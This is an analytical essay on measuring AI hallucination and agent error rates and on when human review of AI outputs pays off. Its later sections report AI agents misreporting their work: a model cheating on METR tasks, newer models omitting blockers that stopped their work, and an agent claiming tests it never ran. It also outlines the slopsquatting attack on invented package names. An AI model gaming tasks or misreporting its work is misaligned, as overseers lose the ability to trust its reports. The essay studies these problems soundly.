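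The models answer from memory, with no documents, search or other tools. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident, and told that declining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each answer. For the coal question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the decimal place, and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than the other models they tried.

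If *c* answers are correct, *p* partially correct and *i* incorrect, and the model declines *a* questions, the three main results are

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}\qquad \text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The net score gives one point for a right answer and subtracts one for an error. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, this penalty suits a user who wants an answer whenever the model's confidence is above 50%.

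### Why the hallucination rate is not the error rate

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% on this test for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning before an answer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. Two Google models had much lower rates at high effort, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

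It would be easy to conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of questions wrong. But the hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right. To find the share of all questions that it got wrong, one has to multiply:

$$\text{error rate}=\text{hallucination rate}\times(1-\text{accuracy})$$

A model with 90% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 59% is wrong on 5.9% of questions. A model with 40% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 11% is wrong on 6.6%, so it makes more errors despite its much lower hallucination rate.

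The next table applies this to four real models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers the current version of the test, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, with 79% right and a net score of 67. Some of the other figures are calculated from rounded published figures, so they are approximate. The last two columns show what each model would score if each error subtracted three or nine points.

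| Model and effort | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 2% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

GPT-6.2 Astra isn't in the table because the announcement omits its exact accuracy, but Artificial Analysis ranks it second, behind Claude Fable 5.2. Its accuracy is therefore between about 65% and 79%, and its error rate between about 12% and 20%.

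Which model is best depends on how much an error costs relative to what a right answer earns. When the two are equal, Claude Fable 5.2 has a clear lead. If a wrong reply about a warranty costs the shop three times what a right one saves, three of the models are about level. At nine times, Claude Fable 5.2 does worse than a model that declines every question, and Gemini 4 Argon comes first despite getting fewer than half the questions right. This comparison is a little unfair to the models that decline less often, since they were not told that errors would cost so much and might have declined more often if they had been.

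A hallucination rate can also rise without any new errors. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 25 wrong and declines 25. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 25 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If its successor learns the answers to 10 of the declined questions, it still gets 25 wrong, but now out of 40, so the rate rises to 62.5%. This could partly explain why GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is higher than the 50% of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but we can't tell without both models' accuracy figures.

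A very low hallucination rate may just mean that a model rarely answers. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, at 1%. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, with a net score of 0.

That ranking also shows how quickly such figures go out of date. In November 2025 GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of the questions. A year later Claude Fable 5.2 was wrong on about 12%, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. An argument for supervision that relies on a 2025 error rate may overstate the problem by a factor of four.

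### What a score on hard questions can tell a shop

A model's measured error rate depends partly on which questions the test's designers choose. If they discard more of the questions that models can answer, every model's error rate goes up. Jackson and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that their groupings of models by reliability apply to question sets of a different difficulty.

The hallucination rate may be more useful to a shop than the accuracy, because it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it can't answer correctly. Suppose the chatbot can correctly answer 970 of the day's 1,000 questions. If its hallucination rate on the other 30 is 59%, it misleads about 18 customers, compared with about three at 11%. The weak point is the assumption that this rate is the same for questions about kettles, with a returns policy supplied, as for questions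 about coal coke answered from memory. AA-Omniscience can't test that assumption because it allows no tools.

When Jackson and colleagues compared results across the six fields, each of three laboratories had the leading model in at least one, so they advise choosing a model for its intended use rather than its overall rank. Artificial Analysis (2026) also runs HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very hard exam questions split evenly between knowledge and reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly but 58% of the knowledge questions, and GPT-6 Astra 78% and 50%. This fits the theory that arbitrary facts are a particular source of errors, although the knowledge questions may simply be harder.

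Another problem is contamination, where a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model can then score well by remembering the test. Artificial Analysis removed the public questions from the current version of its AA-Omniscience test, which has 3,000 private questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The firm also published a new sample, and 86 models scored almost the same on the public and private questions, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This is weak evidence against contamination, because the firm had only just released the sample and had adjusted it to match the private set. It would be more informative if models were doing better on the public questions than on the private ones in a year's time.

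Graders also make mistakes, which matter most for the most careful models. Suppose a grader marks 2% of correct answers as incorrect. Gemini 4 Argon answers 48% of the questions correctly, so this would add about one percentage point to its error rate, half of the 2% reported in the table. It would add slightly more for Claude Opus 5.5, but that is a small part of the model's 17% error rate. Questions can also be faulty, and the current version of the test corrects some that were ambiguous or wrong.

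Finally, the shop may run the model at a different effort setting from the one the testers used. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. More reasoning evidently doesn't always make a model more cautious, and it costs more. On Artificial Analysis's general index of ability, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort, at about $10 per task, and 35 at low effort, at about $1 per task. A shop that pays for low effort shouldn't rely on a score from maximum effort.

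### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model got credit for a question only if it was right on repeated tries and on close variants, the average for the best five fell to 86%.

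Judging by this drop, many of the models' errors come and go with the wording of the question or by chance. If a model had failed the same 3% of questions every time, its score would have stayed at 97%. If it instead had a 3% chance of failing on any try at any question, it would get about 86% of questions right five times in a row, since 0.97⁵ is about 0.86. Real models probably fall somewhere in between.

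The shop therefore needs more than one pass through a list of test questions. The chatbot may answer "Can I return an opened kettle?" correctly and the next day get "I've opened the kettle, can it go back?" wrong. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure a model's best performance and hide its worst, which matters when a service acts without supervision.

These results don't give an everyday error rate either. The questions come from past failures, so they over-represent what models find difficult. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with it than with text. A chatbot that handles only written questions would avoid those errors, but the visual questions are the most relevant part of the test for one that decides refunds from customers' photographs of damaged products.

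### Measurements closer to everyday use

Other researchers study tasks that people already give to language models. Their results range from about 1.5% to 45%, and much of the difference comes from what they count.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety and performance document for the model, reports tests on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, with web search available. A grading model with web access checked the replies for false claims. With GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, 4.5% of factual claims contained an error and 4.8% of replies contained at least one major error. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the figures were 12.7% and 22%. These are true error rates, since they are shares of all claims and all replies, including the correct ones. The mix of questions is also realistic for a general chatbot.

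But when people checked the grader's work, they agreed with it on only 75% of the claims, and a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with the 4.5% being measured. The improvement over o3 is more convincing than either figure alone, because the same grader marked both models. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, and its later reporting has drawn criticism. Fortune (2026) noted a disclaimer in the company's announcement of GPT-6 Astra that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", so a customer who uses one fixed setting can't expect to match every score. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the model's system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

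The lowest figure in medicine comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (Asgari et al., 2025), in which doctors checked 12,999 sentences from 450 notes that language models wrote from transcripts of consultations. The doctors found that 1.47% of the sentences were hallucinations, and judged 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

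A patient's file contains whole notes, though, and these averaged about 29 sentences. If the errors fell at random, about 35% of notes would contain at least one, and about 17% would contain a serious one. Errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would make the true shares lower. The study also averaged over 18 set-ups. The researchers reduced serious errors by improving the prompts and the workflow, so a well-designed service could do better than the average.

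Asgari and colleagues also found an omission rate of 3.45%, more than double the hallucination rate. A note that leaves out an allergy can do as much harm as one that invents a symptom, yet most hallucination tests would not count the omission. The two rates can also change independently. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper relative of GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test about software because it was more likely to omit key facts.

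*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports at least one significant problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Sourcing was the most common fault, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Some assistants, for example, still named Francis as pope weeks after his death.

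The 20% figure is the better one to compare with other error rates, and it is still high for assistants that could search the web. News is difficult for language models because the facts change after training, and an old article can look as authoritative as a new one. However, the models date from the first half of 2025, and the journalists knew the answers came from a machine, which may have made them stricter. The study is good evidence that access to search did not make answers reliable in 2025, but it is a poor guide to how often a current assistant gets the news wrong.

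### Invented software packages

Programmers build software partly from packages of ready-made code, which they download from public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Ghostbusters* that an attacker can register an invented name, attach malicious code to it and wait for a programmer or a coding agent to install it. Security researchers call this attack "slopsquatting".

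*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025), the first large study of invented package names in generated code, collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript samples from 16 models and looked up the packages they named. About 5% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with about 22% for open models. These rates depend much less on a grader's judgement than the other rates in this section, because a package is either in the registry or not. They don't count cases where the model names a real package that does the wrong job.

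When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented package names, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. Repeated errors are the dangerous ones here because an attacker has to guess a name in advance, whereas the problem in *Humanity's First Exam* was that errors came and went. An error rate alone would not show whether errors repeat. If two coding agents each invented 5% of their package names, one at random and the other from a short list, only the second would be easy to attack.

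The models in that study are old, but Spracklen and colleagues cite recent research that found no improvement in the newest leading models, and found that every model invented many of the same names. If that is right, models have become much better at factual questions without improving on package names over the same period, and a developer's claim to have reduced "hallucinations" may not apply to the kind a particular user cares about. Improvement does seem possible. Spracklen and colleagues had a trained model generate code, then trained it further to avoid the package names it had invented. This cut the rate by 88% with little effect on its other programming ability. A similar cut would reduce a rate of 5% to 0.6%.

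### Measuring one service

None of the services and tests described here had an error rate close to zero, so the first premise is plausible as a starting assumption. But on the earlier figures for £40 refunds, with reviews at 50p each, reviewing every refund saves money only if more than about 1.8% of refunds are wrong. The shop can't determine from published figures whether its chatbot's error rate is above 1.8%. The threshold is much lower for a nurse who relies on a model's summary, because the loss from an error is much larger.

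The shop can estimate the chatbot's error rate by running it on a fairly large sample of past claims and having an employee grade the results. If the employee finds one error in 100 randomly chosen claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 5.4%, too wide a range to show whether reviewing every refund is worthwhile. Ten errors in 1,000 claims is also 1%, but the plausible range narrows to between 0.5% and 1.8%, so reviewing every £40 refund would probably cost more than it saved. At 50p a claim, the larger test costs £500, the same as reviewing every refund for a day.

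The result holds only for the setup the shop tested. Legal research tools, for example, retrieve documents before they answer, so their error rates depend on the retrieval as well as the model. The shop also has to repeat the test when the provider replaces the model, because the new one may decline to answer less often, even if it knows more.

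## What unsupervised operation adds to an error rate

Most tests of error rates grade one answer at a time, but an unsupervised agent produces many outputs in a row, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Whether uncaught errors cost more than review (the third premise) therefore depends on how errors build up over a task and how much damage they do before somebody notices.

### How errors build up over steps

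Suppose a task has *n* steps, all of which must go right. If each step goes right with probability *q*, whatever happened in the others, and nobody repairs a mistake, then

$$P(\text{success})=q^{\,n}$$

The refund agent has four steps, from looking up the order to calling the payment function. If each step is 99% reliable, the agent gets about 4% of claims wrong, not 1%. The effect is much larger in longer tasks.

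| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

To complete 99% of its 100-step tasks, an agent needs about 99.99% reliability per step, or one error in 10,000 steps.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, calls independent compounding a useful null model but not a confirmed law. One reason is that agents repair some of their mistakes. If the refund agent mistypes an order number and the database finds no such order, it can reread the customer's message and try again. An agent that errs in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors in time leaves a lasting error in only 0.1% of steps, which raises its success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

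This works only if something reveals the mistake. If the mistyped number belongs to another customer's order, the database returns a normal record and the agent carries on. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes how such an error can pass unnoticed through later steps because each one reuses the earlier result as if it were correct. The final output can then be wrong without contradicting itself, so a person's quick check of the order number early on would be more useful than a careful reading of the output at the end.

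Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this by varying the number of errors in the record of a model's earlier turns, then measuring its accuracy at a later turn. Models became less accurate as the number of errors rose, and larger models were no less affected. However, the Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect. Leading models now usually reason this way, so the effect may matter less than it did in 2025.

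Errors affect fewer tasks when they cluster. Suppose 1,000 runs of 100 steps each contain 1,000 errors in total. About 37% of the runs are free of errors if the errors fall independently, but 90% are if the same number of errors all fall in 100 of the runs. *The Horizon Gap* finds that the evidence points towards this kind of pattern, in which a run either ends well or goes badly off course, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. A company would see fewer failed runs than the formula predicts, but the failures would be worse.

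Long tasks carry another risk, because software often condenses an agent's record to save space. *The Horizon Gap* points out that a method designed to keep what the task needs may drop a safety rule that hasn't come up since the start. The shop might tell its agent in the morning never to refund gift cards, and the condensed record might omit that rule by the time a customer asks for such a refund.

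### Average success and consistent success

As with the repeated questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, an agent that completes 90% of its tasks might fail the same ones every time, or any task one time in ten. Two measures distinguish these cases. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If every attempt at every task has the same probability *p* of success,

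$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=p^k$$

When *p* is 90%, pass@8 is above 99.999% but pass^8 is 43%. For the agent that always fails the same tasks, both are 90%.

Pass@k suits mathematics, where a program can discard the failed proofs. A shop's refund chatbot has to be right the first time with every customer, which is closer to pass^k.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a test of customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to help while using the company's tools and following its rules. The test then compares the company's database with the state it should be in, so an agent that issues the wrong refund fails even if its reply is polite. Agents built on models such as GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks, and pass^8 in the retail part was below 25%. Those models are now obsolete, but researchers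 still use the test.

How consistent the errors are also affects what kind of supervision makes sense. If the refund chatbot always gets opened sale items wrong, the shop can find this out by testing and send all such claims to an employee. If the chatbot has a one-in-ten chance of getting any claim wrong, there is no particular type of claim to send.

### Agent reliability from 2024 to 2026

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers, all at Princeton University, used τ-bench and GAIA, a set of web browsing and file handling tasks. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, and made tools fail at random. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its result.

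Over those 24 months, reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Most models handled broken tools well, but some did worse when a request was merely reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The newer models' confidence matched their average success better. On GAIA, though, their confidence was no better than older models' at separating the tasks they got right from the ones they got wrong, which a company would need to decide which results to review. In the customer-service tasks, the newest models broke the fewest rules, and the most common violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund.

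Newer agents make fewer errors than older ones, but Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measures don't reflect this because they were designed to be independent of accuracy. For a task that an agent completes with probability *p*, the consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and so does one that succeeds once in five, although the first is more useful to a shop. The customer-service results also cover only 26 tasks, because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. The study does support the claim that a company can't infer consistency from rising average accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

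### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it runs each agent six times on each task, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the human time at which it predicts 80%. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can safely work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

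Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists figures from METR's data file, which include these:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

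The ranges around these figures are wide. For Claude Mythos Preview, they run from 8.5 to 55 hours at 50% success and from 1.6 to 6.7 hours at 80%.

Some gap between the two horizons is unavoidable, since longer tasks offer more chances to fail. But if an agent had the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. In the table it is between a quarter and a tenth, because length isn't all that makes a task hard. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that fails some short tasks every time reaches 80% only on much shorter ones.

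Even 80% success would be poor for a refund desk. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending the curve for Claude Mythos Preview gives a 99% horizon of about three minutes, but this estimate is unreliable. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with task length, whereas *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI.

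Newer models can do much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, the ratios in the table suggest an 80% horizon of roughly four to ten hours. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, with success criteria that a program can check, and that agents did worse on messier tasks.

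### Reports of finished work

A time horizon also depends on what counts as finishing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks. METR (2026) put its 50% horizon at about 11 hours if the cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these measurements robust. METR uses software and several people to look for cheating, but a company with no reviewer may see only a message that the work is done.

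The message can be wrong without any cheating, as when the shop's programming agent reported tests it had never run. It can also be incomplete. In November 2026, OpenAI found in two tests that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The new models scored about the same on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, according to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the omissions under the heading "Blocker Deception", but they cause the same problem for a user who thinks the work is complete, whether or not they count as deception.

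A more capable agent can leave more hidden failures than a weaker one. Suppose the weaker agent fails 10 tasks in 100 and mentions the obstacle in 8 of them, leaving 2 failures that look like finished work. If the more capable agent fails only 6 but mentions the obstacle in 3, it leaves 3. A reported failure takes some of an employee's time, and it prompts supervision when supervision is useful. To decide whether to review the work with no reported failure, the shop needs to know how often work that looks finished is wrong.

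### When review pays

The rule for the refunds also applies to an American travel company whose agent changes customers' flights. Review prevents only the losses from errors that the reviewer catches, so reviewing a change is worthwhile when it costs less than the error rate times the catch rate times the loss per uncaught error.

Suppose the agent gets 2% of bookings wrong, an employee reviewing every booking catches 70% of those errors, and each review costs $3. If an uncaught error costs $500, review saves an average of $7 per booking, which is well above its cost. If an uncaught error costs $100, review saves only $1.40 on average, and the company should do without it. Review breaks even when an uncaught error costs about $214.

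Reviewers also stop some correct bookings, and the rule leaves out that cost. If the employee wrongly holds up 3% of correct bookings and each delay costs $20, review costs an average of 59 cents more per booking, and the loss per error needed to justify it rises to about $256.

The rule can mislead when it is applied to an average loss. If 990 of every 1,000 bookings are ordinary ones where an error costs $100, and 10 are group bookings where it costs $20,000, the average loss per error is $299. Under the rule, every booking should then be reviewed, for a net gain of $1,186. But reviewing only the 10 group bookings costs $30 and saves $2,800, for a net gain of $2,770. The third premise can therefore hold for a service on average even when it is false for 99% of its bookings.

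### Losses that are rare, large or hard to undo

The harm from an uncaught error depends largely on whether anyone can still undo it. If an agent books a flight for the wrong date and the airline allows free changes for 24 hours, a customer who notices that evening can fix it with a phone call, but one who notices on the day of the flight has to buy a new ticket. Companies can limit the harm by delaying actions that would otherwise take effect at once, or by reviewing only irreversible ones. There may be few of these. In Anthropic's study of its customers' agents, a model classed 0.8% of tool calls as irreversible, so if it classified them correctly, people would need to review only 8 calls in 1,000.

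The rule for review also treats a certain loss of $1 and a one-in-ten-million chance of losing $10 million as equal. Suppose the travel agent has that chance, on each booking, of deleting all the company's records. A reviewer who would stop 70% of such deletions saves an average of 70 cents per booking, so under the rule the review isn't worth $3. But at 1,000 bookings a day, the company has a nearly 4% chance each year of a loss that might close it. Its owners could reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid that, as people do when they buy insurance. Taking away the agent's permission to delete records would cost even less. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score because good behaviour 99% of the time can hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

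Doubling the number of bookings doubles both the cost of review and the savings, so volume alone does not change the rule. Volume matters when many errors share a cause. An employee who misunderstands a new baggage policy will get a few dozen bookings wrong before a colleague notices, whereas an agent can apply the same misunderstanding to every booking overnight. Customers may also learn which wording gets an undeserved refund and tell others, and then the error rate measured in last month's test no longer applies.

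A daily audit works well for common faults. If a fault affects 10% of bookings, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one affected booking. The same audit would almost never catch an error that happens once in ten million bookings.

### Comparison with people

The employees an agent replaces also make mistakes. If they got 3% of bookings wrong and the agent gets 2% wrong, customers are better off with the agent, as long as its mistakes are no more serious. That is a good reason to use the agent, but it doesn't settle whether to review its work. With the figures above, review would cut uncaught errors from 2% to 0.6%, and whether this is worth $3 depends on what an error costs, not on how often the employees made mistakes. By the same reasoning, a company that never had anyone check its employees' bookings, despite a 3% error rate and equally costly errors, needs a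 further reason to check the agent's. One reason could be that the agent's errors share a cause, whereas employees rarely all make the same mistake on the same night.

METR's time horizons do not provide the human side of this comparison. METR bases most of its human times on successful attempts only, so a "two-hour task" isn't necessarily one that people reliably finish in two hours.

### How much evidence it takes to drop review

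After some months without finding an error, the travel company may want to stop reviewing. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The company can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The limit is where

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

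After 300 clean cases, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, below 0.1%.

With $3 reviews and a $500 loss per error, review stops paying when the error rate falls below about 0.86%. By the 3/*n* rule, 350 clean cases would establish that. But a reviewer who catches only 70% of errors will also report some wrong bookings as clean, and allowing for this raises the number to 500. The catch rate then cancels out, which leaves a simple formula:

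$$\text{clean cases needed}\approx\frac{3\times\text{loss per uncaught error}}{\text{cost of review}}$$

The evidence needed to justify dropping review costs about three times as much as one uncaught error, whatever each review costs. For the $500 bookings that is $1,500, which the company spends in half a day at 1,000 bookings a day. For the group bookings it is $60,000 and 20,000 clean cases, which would take more than five years to collect at ten a day. The provider will have replaced the model several times by then, and each new model restarts the count, so the company will probably never have enough evidence of this kind to stop reviewing group bookings.

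Requiring a clean record is also a severe test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% is good enough to handle the $500 bookings without review, but it has only about a 17% chance of getting through 500 cases without the reviewer finding a mistake. A larger sample that allows a few errors is a fairer test.

The cases must be independent and resemble future ones. If a storm closes one airport and 500 customers ask to move the same flight, their bookings may provide little more evidence than one booking would. The sample also provides no evidence about routes or ticket types it didn't include, so it makes sense to keep auditing a few bookings after full review ends.

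No realistic number of clean cases can show that the worst failures are rare enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An aircraft maker would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophe to establish that rate by counting. Engineers instead work out how each part can fail and add backups. Nobody can yet analyse a language model this way, so a company that needs such a low rate has to achieve it outside the model, mainly by limiting what the agent can do.

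## Whether software can catch the errors instead of a person

The second premise of the argument for supervision is that neither the model nor other software reliably flags false outputs. How reliable the flags need to be depends on what an error costs. In the refund example, 2% of refunds are wrong, an employee would catch 70% of the errors, and each review costs 50p. If software stopped 11% of the errors, reviewing every £40 refund would cost more than it saved. For £400 refunds, the software would have to stop about 91%. Software can also help the employee by picking out the few refunds most likely to be wrong.

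### Declining when unsure

If a chatbot declined exactly the questions it would get wrong, it would need no other checker. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, traces this idea to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should reject a case instead of risking an error.

In selective answering, software scores each answer for how likely it is to be right, and the service sends the answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it declines and can pass the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions the service answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold usually lowers both.

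Suppose the shop grades 1,000 of its chatbot's replies about warranties. A correct reply saves £1 of an employee's time, and a declined question costs 50p because the customer has to wait. The last two columns show the total value of the replies if each error costs £3 or £9.

| Minimum confidence | Answered | Wrong | Errors among answers | Error costs £3 | Error costs £9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
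| None | 1,000 | 96 | 9.6% | £616 | £40 |
| 75% | 900 | 46 | 5.1% | £666 | £390 |
| 85% | 800 | 26 | 3.3% | £596 | £440 |
| 95% | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | £376 | £340 |

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, derive the best threshold for questions that have an answer. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs *L* and declining costs *C*, the model should answer when its probability *p* of being right satisfies

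$$p\ \ge\ \frac{L-C}{1+L}$$

This gives 62.5% for the £3 errors and 85% for the £9 errors, which fits the table. When declining costs nothing, it reduces to the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for grading.

More capable models are not always better at declining questions they can't answer. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which the models should have declined because the question lacked information or assumed something false. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75% of the answerable questions and GPT-5 answered 61%, but GPT-5.6 Sol declined only 62% of the questions it should have, while GPT-5 declined 80%. The researchers also ran four models with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, all four answered more questions correctly but declined fewer of the ones they should have. MiMo V2.5's correct refusals fell from 82% to 58%. A shop that switches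 to a stronger model, or pays for more reasoning, may therefore need to set its threshold again.

The shop also cannot take a model's confidence at face value. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six open models on eight datasets. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and they tended to be most overconfident where they were most often wrong. The shop has to grade some answers to its own questions to learn how often those with a confidence score of 90% are correct.

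### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal methods use graded cases to set a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies such a method to the separate claims in a reply. A chatbot might tell a customer that a kettle has a two-year warranty, that the warranty covers the heating element and that collection is free. Software scores each claim and deletes any that fall below the threshold. If only the third does, the customer sees the first two.

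To set the threshold, an employee grades the claims in, say, 99 past replies. For each reply, the software finds the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. If the shop wants a 90% guarantee, the software sorts these 99 thresholds and adopts the 90th smallest. With *n* graded replies and a permitted failure rate of α, the guarantee is

$$1-\alpha\ \le\ P(\text{every remaining claim is correct})\ \le\ 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

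The upper limit also requires that deleting more claims never makes a correct reply incorrect. The lower limit holds if the next reply resembles the graded ones. The threshold it needs is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest threshold among the graded replies.

Mohri and Hashimoto applied this method to GPT-4. The share of entirely correct replies rose from 30% to 80% for short biographies, from 78% to 93% for factual questions and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while most of the claims remained.

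However, the guarantee holds only on average over all questions, not for each kind of question. In the earlier example, 900 of the shop's daily questions were simple and 100 involved two rules. A chatbot that gets every simple question right and every two-rule question wrong satisfies a 90% guarantee.

Some conformal guarantees also count a declined question as a success, because they limit wrong answers as a share of all questions asked. A chatbot that declines 800 of 1,000 questions and answers 100 of the other 200 wrongly would meet a 10% limit, although half of its answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues for limiting errors among the answers given, because anyone can see whether the system answered.

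Filtering can leave very little to read. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets produced many empty or uninformative replies, which the usual measure counts as correct. Declining has a minimum, too. If a model is wrong on a share μ of questions and the target for errors among its answers is α, Kotte shows that it must decline at least

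$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

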